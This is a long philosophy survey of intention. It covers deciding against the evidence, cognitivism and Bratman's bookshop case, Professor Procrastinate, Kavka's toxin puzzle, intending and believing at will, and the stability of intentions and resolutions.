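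The strictest evidentialist would advise Marta not to decide to quit. Marušić replies that this would also rule out decisions to learn Chinese, save for a house or look after one's parents when they are old. The advice also comes too late for someone who has already decided, just as a person who should not have walked into a minefield may do best to stand still once she is there. His most important objection is that whether to quit is a practical question, so evidence that Marta is likely to fail can't settle it alone. Her odds affect whether trying is worthwhile, but even a one-in-four chance of giving up cigarettes may be well worth the effort.

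A milder evidentialist would say that Marta may have better evidence than the survey figures. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that people's evidence often supports believing they will do what many others have failed to do. D'Cruz and Kalef argue similarly that someone whose lover is going to war may know something private about her relationship or have a distinctive plan for staying faithful. Marušić excludes such advantages from his example, but real people often have some. Marta's age might help, for instance, since the success rate in *Patterns of disparity* peaked at 35.7% for women aged 33. Even that rate would leave success unlikely, so the problem remains for many ordinary decisions.

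### Beliefs that aim to come true

Marušić rejects the evidentialist principle for actions that are up to us. Whether Marta smokes again is up to her, so he thinks she should settle that question by her reasons for quitting. He also thinks that if it is rational for her to decide seriously to quit, it is rational for her to believe that she will.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate the idea with a marathon that assigns places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place. If you get one and nothing outside your control interferes, you also have an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But you can't decide to win the lottery, so you have to plan to run if you get a place, whereas it would make no sense to plan to run if you run.

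They draw a similar contrast between two things that might stop you from running on the day. You might injure your ankle, or you might want to stay in bed. You can foresee both, but only the injury would give you a reason not to run. Your decision to run can therefore include an exception for injury, but if it also includes one for not feeling like running, you have only decided to see how you feel on the day.

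You also reason in a different direction when you decide than when you forecast. When you forecast whether a politician will enter an election, you are trying to match a fact that doesn't depend on your reasoning. When you decide to run yourself, whether you run depends partly on the reasoning behind your decision. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that your belief that you will run doesn't need the evidence a forecast would need.

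Marušić uses an example from Richard Feldman to show why this doesn't permit people to believe whatever they like. Suppose your head of department offers a raise to everyone who, in thirty seconds, believes that the lights in their office are on. You can acquire the belief by switching them on. Marušić adds that if she had asked you to believe that the lights would be on in half an hour, you could form that belief now by deciding to switch them on when you got back to your office. You couldn't use this method to believe in God, since you have no control over whether God exists.

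The account therefore needs a test for what is up to us. Marušić proposes that doing something is up to you if and only if, in every relevant possible situation in which you fail, you fail because you stop trying. On this test, quitting is up to Marta, but getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, who may fail despite her best efforts. The word "relevant" matters because staying married also depends on one's spouse. When two people are exchanging vows, Marušić sets aside the possibility that the other person will end the marriage.

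Marušić and Schwenkler think that if you are considering running a race, you should treat evidence that you will probably fail as evidence that the race is difficult, and use it to judge whether the race is worth the trouble and how to prepare. You might join a training group, or watch films about runners during the week before so that you don't lose heart.

But a task can be difficult because it takes effort, even when there is little risk of failure. Someone may find it exhausting to dig a garden and have no doubt that she will finish. If Marta considers only the effort of quitting, she might decide to keep cigarettes in the kitchen and resist smoking them. To see why that is a bad plan, she has to admit that she would probably smoke them. Hieronymi thinks that people can use the same evidence both to plan and to predict. She argues that the problem in such cases is often unreliability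 rather than effort, because making the right decision later might be the easiest course if people could rely on themselves to make it. She grants that she may therefore still need to answer Marušić's problem.

Planning also makes it harder to find a case in which someone should believe against the evidence. If Marta gets treatment and avoids her friends who smoke, her odds may improve enough for the evidence to support believing that she will quit. If her odds remain too low, it is hard to see why she should use the evidence to choose her precautions but disregard it when judging whether they will be enough.

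### Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs

Velleman, who identifies intentions with beliefs of this kind, agrees that people can form them by thinking about what they want. On his account, people make these beliefs true because they want to know and understand what they are doing. If you decide on an espresso, you come to believe that you will have one, and believing it helps make it true.

Once you hold such a belief, you have evidence for it, because the belief makes the action likely. You couldn't have had this evidence before, so it can't have prompted the belief. This lets Velleman stay close to evidentialism. He holds that people aren't entitled to intend something unless they have reason to think they will do it if they intend to. Someone in a café easily meets this condition. Marta has reason to think she will probably fail even if she intends to quit, so on this account she doesn't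 seem entitled to intend it.

Marušić objects that wanting or valuing something very much need not make you equally likely to do it. If you form a belief from your preferences, you may therefore be far more confident than the evidence warrants. He also thinks a belief is epistemically rational only if it is based on evidence, and you can't base a belief on evidence that exists only because you already hold it. Finally, he points out that if the espresso machine broke down, you would have had the same belief when you ordered, but it would not have made itself true. He therefore says that such beliefs aim to be made true, and leaves open whether they are intentions or separate states.

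Rae Langton has objected that on Velleman's account, forming an intention requires a leap of faith. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that there is no such leap if beliefs about what is up to us don't need evidence. This will persuade only those who already accept that these beliefs are exempt from needing evidence. They also concede that evidence can still prevent such a belief from being knowledge. Suppose you correctly do a long calculation by hand, then learn that people like you often make mistakes in such calculations. You no longer know the answer, even though you got it right. Similarly, even if Marta does quit, she did not know on Sunday that she would.

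### Intending to stop at the bookshop

Cognitivism is the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. Bratman rejects it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that he is absent-minded and tends to ride home on automatic pilot once he is on his bicycle. The man believes neither that he will stop nor that he will forget. In another example, someone intends to carry out a difficult rescue. He is confident that he will do his best at each stage, but has doubts about whether he will succeed.

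Bratman thinks neither man need be irrational, though he accepts that it is normally irrational to intend to do something while believing one won't do it. Marta falls between these cases, since she believes only that she is likely to fail.

Another of his objections concerns people who are mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose Marta intends to see a specialist on Tuesday, knows that she must book first, and wrongly believes that she intends to book. Her beliefs about what she will do may all fit together, but she is still making a mistake, because she intends the end without intending the necessary means. If intentions were only beliefs, this mistake would be hard to explain.

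Cognitivists can reply that the man on the bicycle has a more modest intention than Bratman claims, such as to stop if he remembers. But this reply fits poorly with Marušić and Schwenkler's own account of conditions. They say that your decision to run can allow for an injured ankle because the injury is a reason not to run. Forgetting gives the man no reason not to stop at the bookshop. If he got home without the book, he would be annoyed with himself for failing to do what he had intended, and would not think that forgetting excused him.

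Marušić also appeals to how people express intentions. The man would normally say "I'll stop at the bookshop", and it would be absurd to add "and I probably won't". He could naturally say "I intend to stop, but I may forget", but Marušić thinks "I intend" then expresses less than a full intention, just as "I believe it's open" often expresses less than full belief. This argument may also count against attitudes that Marušić accepts. "I won't smoke again, but I don't know that I won't" sounds almost as odd, yet on Marušić's view Marta can rationally believe the first half and has to accept the second. The oddness may therefore come from stating something flatly while admitting a doubt, and need not show that anything is wrong with her attitudes.

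Velleman asks why the man should plan around stopping at the bookshop, by bringing money for the book or refusing to meet someone across town at the same time, if he has no view about whether he will stop there. Bratman answers that uncertainty complicates planning but doesn't make it impossible. The man can bring the money and also ask the shop to keep the book until tomorrow. This works as long as he doesn't have to prepare for failure in everything he does.

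In his interview with Marshall, Marušić points out that Bratman himself requires intentions and beliefs to form "a consistent model" of the future, and asks what such a model could be other than a view of what will happen. But a timetable and a travel plan also have to be consistent with each other, and they are different things. The bookshop case seems a good counterexample to cognitivism. The man has settled whether to stop, makes preparations and will blame himself if he forgets, so the only reason to deny that he intends to stop is cognitivism itself.

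Marta might also plan as if she will succeed without believing that she will. Bratman calls this acceptance. Marušić compares it with laying a place at dinner for a friend, Caitlin, who probably can't come. You couldn't sincerely promise your son that she will be there, or seriously decide that she will. But whether Caitlin comes is not up to you, whereas Marta can decide to quit because quitting is up to her. The example shows that acceptance is not enough for a decision, but not that a decision needs belief.

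### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the example of Professor Procrastinate in 1986. A journal asks him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review on time, and only his own habits would stop him. He always puts things off, so if he accepts he will probably never write it, which would be worse than declining.

Marušić thinks the professor may responsibly promise the review if he takes his record seriously when planning how to write it, and so makes it credible that he will finish it. D'Cruz and Kalef think this standard is too low. If he fails and the editor has made no other arrangements, she can fairly blame him for having promised. The review's importance gives him good reason to work hard at it, but it doesn't entitle him to invite her to rely on him.

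Hieronymi also thinks it would be irresponsible for the professor simply to redouble his resolve. She contrasts him with Oedipus, who learns from the oracle that he will kill his father. Oedipus is right to resist, and his resolve never weakens, so the Fates have to deceive him. The professor, however, predicts that his resolve itself will give way. As she puts it, "Resistance can be recommended only to the strong." He would do better to raise the stakes for himself with a bet or, if that won't work, to decline.

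Hieronymi thinks something is still wrong even if the bet works. When all is well, people can count on themselves to do later what they now think best, but the professor has to plan around his own future decision as if someone else were going to make it. She regards this disunity as an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

She distinguishes it from what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, which involves pretending about one's own part in what one does. A person can be in bad faith by pretending that a prediction has left her nothing to decide. Sartre's gambler makes the opposite mistake by treating his decision to stop gambling as if it could keep him from gambling without any further effort. The professor makes neither mistake when he declines the review, because he accepts that any delay would be his own doing.

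### Pierre and the secret

In White's examples, a man gives in to such a prediction. A friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and thinks he will almost certainly reveal this one sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, Pierre expects that if he stays silent he will let the secret out later, when it would do his friend much more harm, so he tells it now in company where it will do little damage.

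Both versions of Pierre betray the secret because they expect to betray it anyway, but only the one who wants to impress people seems clearly to be in the wrong. White explains the difference with a rule against opportunism. People may not "take advantage of anticipated wrongdoing or imprudence" to gain something they would have to give up if they were better or stronger. A loyal Pierre would have to do without the crowd's approval, so the actual Pierre can't use his disloyalty as an excuse to seek it. But a loyal Pierre would also want to protect his friend's reputation, so the actual Pierre can still act for that reason.

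Hieronymi agrees with White about both cases but explains them differently. White objects that the Pierre who wants to impress people treats a flaw in his character as an advantage. Hieronymi points out that the Pierre who limits the damage also reasons from his own weakness, and he seems to do nothing wrong in that. She thinks the other Pierre's mistake is acting to win the crowd's approval, the kind of reason that would later lead him to betray his friend, and he already thinks that betrayal would be a poor decision. On her view, people who can't count on themselves should still plan by the values they would act on if they could.

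The two explanations may give different answers in other cases. Suppose Marta is sure that she will start smoking again, so she cancels an expensive treatment and gives the money to a hospital. White's rule seems to forbid this, because with a stronger will she would have spent the money on treatment. Hieronymi's criticism of Pierre doesn't apply to her, because giving money away doesn't make anyone more tempted to smoke. If the treatment would be wasted, giving the money away seems sensible, which slightly favours Hieronymi's explanation. If the treatment might have worked, Marta has made the different mistake of giving up too soon.

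That mistake is easy to make because people who are tempted have a motive to predict that they will give in. Hieronymi suspects that the Pierre who limits the damage seems acceptable partly because he appears to have planned ahead. The other Pierre seems to be giving in on the spot, using an argument he would have rejected before he was tempted.

### When the evidence should win

Evidence should overrule a decision when it shows that the outcome does not depend on the person, as with the marathon lottery, or when failure is likely and a failed attempt would be worse than none. Professor Procrastinate should therefore decline the review unless he can find a way to make himself write it, because if he accepted and failed, the editor would lose the chance to ask someone else. Marta loses much less if she fails, and she can try again, so her poor odds should not stop her from deciding to quit.

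Her odds of success should still affect what she believes and what she tells others. If her family asks how likely she is to succeed, she should answer from the evidence, including what she knows about herself and what she has changed. Marušić is right that she shouldn't treat giving in as something that will merely happen to her. But his arguments don't show that she must believe she will succeed, and she can decide to do something while it is still uncertain whether she will do it.

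If so, the permeability condition can't require that a decision make the action likely. Suppose Marta would have a one-in-fifty chance of stopping if she hadn't decided to, and her decision raises it to one in four. She will probably still fail, but her decision has made her more than twelve times as likely to succeed.

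## Whether an intention can be formed without deliberation

Lena took a year to decide to resign, but people don't take long to decide most of what they intend on an ordinary day. They fill the kettle, take the nearest supermarket trolley and brake when a dog runs into the road, and they seem to intend each of these actions. If they do, people can form intentions without considering reasons for and against.

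### Habits, snap reactions and arbitrary choices

Mele (2018) writes in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* that he doesn't decide to unlock his office door in the morning, because he thinks of a decision as a response to uncertainty about what to do and has none when he reaches the door. He acquires the intention passively, which means only that he does nothing to form it. He still unlocks the door intentionally, just as he would if he had decided to.

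Mele's behaviour looks like that of a man who is settled on getting into his office, though one could object that he intends nothing and moves his hand only out of habit. If the key stuck, he would jiggle it or go to find a porter, and if a colleague asked what he was doing, he could say at once. By contrast, someone who taps his foot under the desk doesn't look for another way to tap it when a box is in the way.

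Snap reactions raise the same difficulty. In a story that Mele and Thomas Nadelhoffer gave to 202 people online, Filomena is waiting at a red light and presses the gas pedal when it turns green. About 97% agreed that she pressed it intentionally, and 94% that she intended to. Some researchers would disagree because they call an action intentional only if no outside signal triggers it, but the survey suggests that they are using the word in a technical sense. Anyone who denies that Filomena intended to press the pedal is also departing from ordinary usage, though the survey doesn't show what goes on in a driver's mind.

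People also choose between things they have no reason to rank. Suppose you want a tin of tomatoes and there are forty identical tins on the shelf. You have a reason to take one, but no reason to take any particular one. Benjamin Libet gave people a choice of this sort by asking them to flex a wrist whenever they wished. On average, brain activity began to build up 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but participants reported becoming aware of an urge or decision only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the decision occurs in the brain before the person is aware of it. Mele replies that there is no good reason to think that a decision happens when the brain activity begins.

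Libet's task is more relevant than his timing results to whether an intention requires deliberation, because participants had no reason to prefer one moment to the next and so had nothing to weigh. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious* compares their intentions to the intention to order banana ice cream, which simply comes to mind when someone asks which flavour you would like. It concludes that such intentions must form outside consciousness, and that Libet's findings should therefore not have surprised anyone.

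Mele nevertheless counts arbitrary picking as deciding. Shepherd adds that even a very quick choice may involve some deliberation. For example, the shopper notices two tins, is unsure for a moment, and realises that it doesn't matter which she takes. If this is right, picking shows that people can form an intention without finding better reasons for one option, but not that they can form one without settling a question about what to do. The office door and the green light are stronger counterexamples, because Mele and Filomena had no open question to settle.

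### Animals and small children

A toddler who drags a chair to the kitchen counter seems to intend to get the biscuits, and a cat creeping through the grass seems to intend to catch the bird. It is doubtful that either can ask itself whether to do so. If neither can, these cases count against even the weak reading of the condition, which requires only that an agent with intentions be capable of deliberating.

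Shepherd's account of what deliberation requires makes the animal case less clear. Drawing on Elisabeth Camp, he says that an agent must be able to recombine its representations into new thoughts, and to have those thoughts without a prompt from its surroundings. An animal that could freely recombine ideas, but only ideas of what it was perceiving, could rarely use this ability. The agent's thinking must also have a goal, or it is only mind-wandering. Susan Hurley has argued that many animals have such abilities only in certain practical settings, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". An animal might therefore be able to consider alternatives when looking for food, for example, but not when facing a rival.

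*The will* offers a different theory, which treats an intention as a high-level motor plan that has become active. An active plan suppresses its competitors and so tends to sustain itself. The cat could easily have an intention in this sense, and would be settled on catching the bird without deliberating. The theory seems well suited to what an agent is doing now, but it is harder to apply to Lena on Wednesday, who is eating lunch and thinking about something else but still intends to resign on Friday.

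### Intentions as answers

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that intending involves answering a question but doesn't require deliberation. If you believe that the butler committed the murder, people can ask you what shows that he did. If you intend to clean your flat tonight, they can ask you why you should clean it. They couldn't ask for the same kind of reason if you merely hoped or predicted that you would. Hieronymi concludes that the belief involves an answer to whether the butler did it, and the intention involves an answer to whether to clean. People may give such answers implicitly, unconsciously, on the spur of the moment or for no reason.

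She takes the test from Anscombe, who observed that anyone who acts intentionally is open to a certain kind of "why?" question. "For no particular reason" answers that question, while someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects it. In Mele's story, Filomena's old car also blows exhaust fumes at a cyclist behind her. If a passenger asked why she was pressing the pedal, she could say that the light had changed, but if he asked why she was choking the cyclist, she could only say that she hadn't realised she was. The shopper can answer the question by saying that all the tins were the same.

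This seems to deal with the counterexamples. Hieronymi infers the implicit answer from the fact that Filomena is answerable in the same way as she would be if she had thought about the question and settled it. She doesn't claim that a psychologist could find a hidden process of answering in Filomena's head. If researchers established beyond doubt that nothing like considering whether to press the pedal had happened in Filomena, that would refute the claim that every intention comes from deliberation, but it would not affect Hieronymi's claim.

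She has therefore replaced a claim about how intentions arise with a claim about what people can be asked to answer for once they have them. Both claims could be constitutive, but only the first resembles the claim that a burn must be caused by the sun to be a sunburn. The difference matters in a variant of Hieronymi's story about the chip, in which the scientists skip your decision and simply make you settled on a walk at noon. A friend could still ask why you should walk, and you would have to come up with a reason, say that you had none, or change your mind. You would be answerable for the intention even though you never decided to walk. Hieronymi considers a similar case in which a pill might leave someone with a belief and make her answerable for it in all the usual ways, but takes no view on whether this is possible.

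If, as she claims, intending to do something means having an answer to whether to do it, an intention should depend on reasons for doing it. A reward for having the intention shouldn't help you form it unless the reward also gives you a reason to act. One famous thought experiment separates the reward from any reason to act.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind and don't drink.

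| At midnight | In the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | You drink | A million dollars and a day's illness |
| You intend to drink | You don't drink | A million dollars |
| You don't intend to drink | You drink | A day's illness |
| You don't intend to drink | You don't drink | Nothing |

You would most like to have the intention and then not drink. But if you are planning at midnight to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka says, you intend to intend to. You would happily put up with the illness for a million dollars, so you might resolve to drink. But you know tonight that by ten o'clock you will either have the money or not, and that drinking will then only make you ill.

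Your family suggests that you promise someone you will drink, sign a contract that gives all your money to a political party you detest if you don't, or hire a hitman to make sure you do. Each would give you a reason to drink, but your daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract for the offer and points out that it forbids them all. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts. You look for evidence that earlier winners always drank, but you are the first person to get the offer. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the toxin, but that doesn't help either.

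In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Kavka takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The prize gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He concludes that you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. If intentions were inner performances, or orders people gave themselves, he thinks you could just perform one at midnight.

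The contract in Kavka's story bans hypnosis. It would not need to if a hypnotist could not give someone a real intention to drink. The story therefore allows that people could acquire an intention without answering the question of whether to act. The difficulty arises only for someone who knows the facts and must form the intention by making up her own mind.

Hieronymi compares the toxin offer with two others. If someone in a bar offers you five dollars to intend to down a whiskey, you can decide to drink it, and so have the intention and win the money. If he offers you five dollars to intend to jump out of a second-storey window, the money seems to count in favour of jumping, but far too little to convince you. The million dollars doesn't count in favour of drinking the toxin at all, because by the afternoon the intention will no longer be useful to you. On her explanation, the delay causes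 the problem, and a bigger prize would not solve it.

This explanation has an odd result in John Broome's variation, in which the billionaire wants you to intend to drink a glass of water at noon tomorrow. By noon you will again have nothing to gain from the intention, but most people would probably expect to win. Hieronymi allows that people may decide on an action on a whim when nothing counts against it. Yet she becomes less confident the longer she thinks about it, because the slightest reason not to drink would stop her, and she doubts that anyone can decide tonight to act on a whim tomorrow.

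Picking a tin suggests that people can have intentions without a reason for the exact thing they choose, so in Kavka's story the prospect of illness may do more than the lack of a reason to drink to stop you from forming the intention. Kavka seems to leave room for this, since he says you can't intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". But the shopper has a reason to take one of the tins, while in the water case you will have no reason to drink any water, so it is unclear how little reason an intention can rest on. In the toxin case, both explanations appeal to reasons for and against drinking.

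Another possible explanation for why you can't intend to drink is that you expect not to. This explanation still depends on reasons for acting, since you expect not to drink only because you foresee that you will have no reason to. It is a claim about the nature of intending, which Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, treats as part of the puzzle, along with the question of when intentions are rational.

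### Drinking the toxin anyway

Some philosophers think that a rational person could win the million. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, the most prominent are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. In works including *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), Gauthier argues that people do better if they can bind themselves to a course of action. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's condition for when this is rational. You can rationally commit yourself to an action and later consider only options that fit the commitment, even if another option would then be better for you, provided you expect to do better by carrying out the commitment than if you had never made one.

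If you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of illness, then tomorrow afternoon drinking the toxin will leave you with the equivalent of $990,000, and not drinking it will leave you with the full million. Kavka therefore says you will have every reason not to drink. Gauthier instead compares the $990,000 with what you would have had without the commitment, which is nothing. Since drinking comes out ahead in this comparison, you can decide tonight to drink, and the scanner will detect a real intention.

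Gauthier's condition doesn't require people to carry out every useful plan. If a country threatens to retaliate in order to deter an attack, and the attack comes anyway, retaliating may leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat. In that case, the condition doesn't permit retaliation.

Critics deny that the benefits of an intention can make the intended action rational. *On the Rationalist* (2009) argues that Gauthier fails to transfer rationality from the intention to the drinking, and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen. The basic difficulty is that drinking achieves nothing at three in the afternoon, when the money is already safe. Gauthier can answer that people who reason this way never get the money, but this shows that being someone who drinks would be useful, not that drinking makes sense. Similarly,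 a reputation for rages might keep burglars away, but smashing one's own furniture in a rage would still be foolish.

Kavka stipulates that you do not take pride in never releasing yourself from a promise to yourself. People who do value such steadfastness for its own sake could win the prize, because keeping a promise to themselves would give them a reason to drink the toxin. They are therefore not a counterexample to the view that intentions follow reasons for acting.

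Gauthier disagrees with Kavka about who gets the money. He thinks you can intend to drink the toxin because you can conclude that drinking is rational, not that you can intend it while thinking you should not. Both philosophers therefore treat the intention as depending on an answer to whether to drink, but they disagree about what may count towards that answer. This makes the puzzle better evidence for Hieronymi's claim, because the support doesn't depend on Kavka being right about who gets the money.

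### Believing at will

Kavka ends by comparing intentions with beliefs. You can't believe whatever you want, because your evidence constrains you, and he thinks reasons for acting constrain your intentions in the same way. Philosophers had debated whether you can believe something at will since Bernard Williams's "Deciding to Believe". Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth. If you could acquire a belief at will, you could acquire it whether or not it was true, and you would know that you could. But it is hard to see how you could regard a belief as your view of the facts while knowing you had adopted it regardless of them.

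Jonathan Bennett found a gap in this argument by imagining a community called Credam. Its members can occasionally acquire a useful belief at will, as long as they already have some evidence for it. They then forget how they got the belief. If someone tells them, they either reject what they are told or lose the belief. Because they forget, they can regard the belief as aiming at truth even though they acquired it at will.

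Hieronymi accepts this counterexample to Williams but denies that the people of Credam believe at will in the way that people act at will. When you go out to buy milk, the same reasons explain your intention, your walk to the shop and your standing in the queue. If someone in Credam wills himself to believe that the butler is innocent because his life depends on it, the danger explains why he tries to acquire the belief. But once he has the belief, he has to answer for whether the butler is innocent. His power lets him produce a belief in himself very quickly, as a pill might, but making himself believe something is still different from believing it.

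Hieronymi says that people can't intend at will, in the same sense that they can't believe at will. Concluding that it would be good to intend to retaliate isn't the same as concluding that you should retaliate. You might rig your bombs to explode at home unless you launch them at an attacker, which would give you a reason to launch them. But then you would be managing your intention from outside, much as the toxin drinker would by hiring a hitman.

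There are still large differences between intending and believing. Reasons for having an intention often become reasons for the action. If your boss cares only that you are willing to finish a job today, you can decide to finish it in order to please her. This almost never happens with belief, because how useful it is to think the butler innocent has no bearing on whether he is. People can also settle on either of two equally good options, but they can't sensibly settle on a belief when they find the evidence evenly balanced. In *Intending, believing, and supposing at will*, Shepherd argues that there is good reason to think people sometimes intend at will, and no good reason to think they believe at will. He suggests that they suppose instead.

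Hieronymi and Shepherd disagree less than they appear to. Hieronymi accepts that people can intend to do something simply by deciding to do it. She denies only that they can form the intention for reasons that have no bearing on whether to do it. Whether belief is so different from intention is also open to dispute. McCormick (2018), in *Responding to Skepticism about Doxastic Agency*, thinks that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss the possibility of believing for reasons other than evidence. Even if she is wrong, the comparison supports a modest view of deliberation. Reasons limit what people can intend, but they often leave several options open, and people may then choose one without any further reason.

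### Whether deciding is an action

Settling a matter seems to be something a person does, and Mele and Shepherd likewise regard a decision as a momentary mental action. Galen Strawson thinks that most decisions are rational reflexes, in which reasoning reaches its conclusion by itself. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, on which people control their deliberation but the decision results from it automatically.

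Shepherd takes the passive view seriously because of the problem of control described earlier, but he offers a solution. In one of his examples, Sue swivels her hips while dancing. She hasn't planned the swivel, but it is intentional because it comes from her intention to dance and her attention to the music and the other dancers. In the same way, he thinks, the intention to decide guides a person through imagining and comparing her options until she sees that it is time to settle on the plan she is attending to. The decision gets its content from that plan. Another of his examples is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who decided not to take an open shot with six seconds left in a 1987 final. Johnson had no definite decision in mind beforehand.

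Shepherd also asks why anyone who accepts that people actively deliberate should deny that they actively decide. This point is weaker, because activity can lead to something passive. A person may work hard to remember a name, such as by going through the alphabet, and the name still just comes to her. But Shepherd's account of Sue shows how a decision could be under someone's control without her choosing it in advance.

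If Mele and Shepherd are right, some intentions must arise without a decision. On their view, a decision is an intentional action partly because it comes from an earlier intention to decide what to do. If people had to form that intention by deciding too, they would need a still earlier intention, and so on without end. Hugh McCann avoids the regress by saying that decisions are intentional in themselves and need no earlier intention, but Shepherd objects that this leaves it mysterious how people control what they decide.

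On the passive view, a person can still answer a question without performing an act of deciding. Shepherd himself allows that someone may deliberate, conclude that one option is best and acquire the intention passively, because her judgement has ended her uncertainty. If that is what happened to Lena on Sunday evening, she still answered the question of whether to resign. So the deliberation condition doesn't depend on whether the passive view is right. The dispute may matter more for theories of responsibility, since many philosophers hold people responsible chiefly because they control their decisions.

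### The reading that survives

The strong reading is false if it means that people form every intention by weighing reasons, or even by settling an open question, because Mele's intention to unlock his door is a counterexample to both. On Hieronymi's version, every intention leaves a person answerable for why she should do what she intends. Cases like Mele's don't refute this version, but it is about having an intention, not forming one.

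There is still a good argument for the weak reading. Suppose the chip gives you an intention to walk and keeps it in place whatever you think. You learn that the path is flooded and agree that walking would be stupid, but you find yourself lacing your shoes. You would probably think of this as a compulsion, and it would be strange for a friend to ask you to justify it. If you could drop the plan on hearing about the flood, it would seem much more like your own intention, even though you never considered whether to form it. It seems that an intention can start without deliberation, but that the person who has it must be able to reconsider it.

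The toddler and the cat are harder cases for the weak reading. Hieronymi says that an attitude can be open to criticism even when the creature that has it can't understand the criticism, and she cites small children as believers who lack the concept of belief. The cat responds to its circumstances by giving up the chase when the bird flies off, but it can do this without considering whether to go on. If it intends to catch the bird, the weak reading is too demanding for intentions about what one is doing now.

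The weak reading is easier to defend for intentions about the future. Suppose Lena has decided to resign, and on Wednesday her boss offers her a raise. She can reconsider whether to resign, or she can refuse to because she has already made up her mind, but either way she has to be able to see that there is a question. An agent that could never see this might keep a plan from Sunday to Friday, but it would be hard to say that the agent, rather than whatever had installed the plan, was settled on anything.

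## Whether an intention must influence later behaviour

The permeability condition holds that forming an intention must be able to change what a person is disposed to do. Suppose Lena decides on Sunday to resign, and on Wednesday her boss offers her a raise. She has to be able to reconsider, but if she reconsidered whenever anyone mentioned a reason to stay, her decision would make little difference to her week. The best-known argument for the condition starts from what people need intentions for.

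### What an intention does between Sunday and Friday

Someone who could instantly work out the best thing to do at every moment would have little use for plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman bases his account on people's limited resources for thinking and their need to coordinate. Lena can't weigh up her whole career every morning, and her sister, who has offered to lend her money while she looks for work, needs to know what Lena plans to do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that are still incomplete. On Sunday, Lena doesn't know what she will say to her boss, but she can work that out on Thursday.

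Bratman gives intentions several roles, the most obvious of which is controlling conduct. Alonso describes someone who wants all evening to see the latest Scorsese film but stays at home with a novel. If he had still intended to go when the time came, he would normally at least have tried. Similarly, if Lena still intends to resign on Friday morning and nothing stops her, she will normally set off for her boss's office.

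Her intention also affects how she thinks before then. When a colleague grumbles about the job market on Monday, Lena doesn't reconsider, because she has already taken it into account. She looks up her notice period and drafts the letter, because she now has to prepare to resign. When someone offers her a share in a parking space for next year, she says no without comparing prices, because the offer doesn't fit her plan.

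If Lena did all of this except look up her notice period, she would be disorganised, but she would still intend to resign. If she did none of it and carried on as before, only the memory of thinking "I'll resign", and perhaps of feeling relieved, would remain of Sunday's decision. On Bratman's account it is hard to see why anyone would call this an intention, since it wouldn't save her any thought and her sister couldn't rely on it.

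This argument supports the weak reading of the condition better than the strong one. Hearts are for pumping blood, but a stopped heart is still a heart. Someone could similarly say that Lena's idle intention is still an intention, but a broken one. The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon can recognise a stopped heart by its shape, but nobody can recognise an idle intention that way.

Alonso explains that Bratman also thinks people hold their intentions to certain standards, such as intending the means they believe necessary. This helps to explain how someone can still intend to do something after failing to take a step towards it. If Lena realises on Thursday that she never looked up her notice period, she will think she has slipped up, whereas she would have no reason to reproach herself if she had only hoped to resign.

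### Keeping the question closed

Some intentions are much easier to give up than others. Alonso describes a man doodling in a café for no reason. When a neighbour he likes walks in, he stops to talk, and almost any other reason would have made him stop too. If an annoying neighbour walks in instead, the man may keep doodling to avoid a conversation, and he will then ask his wife to wait if she suggests leaving. Alonso concludes that intentions are in themselves less stable than philosophers usually suppose, and that they become more stable when based on reasons. If so, Lena's year of deliberation affects how stable her decision is, even though people can form intentions without deliberating.

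Bratman emphasises cases in which people don't deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention. They habitually leave some questions closed and reopen others, and he judges these habits largely by their consequences. But people might follow a generally useful habit even when breaking it would plainly be better, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship" in a related debate. Bratman restricts his theory to avoid this problem.

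Temptation is especially difficult because it can change a person's judgement as well as her desires. On Friday morning the office is sunny, someone has brought cake, and Lena begins to think that the job isn't so bad. If she reconsiders now, she may weigh her reasons honestly and still get the wrong answer.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks people protect themselves from this by making resolutions. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) describes his view that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention about the first. For example, Lena intends to resign on Friday, and she also intends not to change her mind because of a pleasant morning. According to a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

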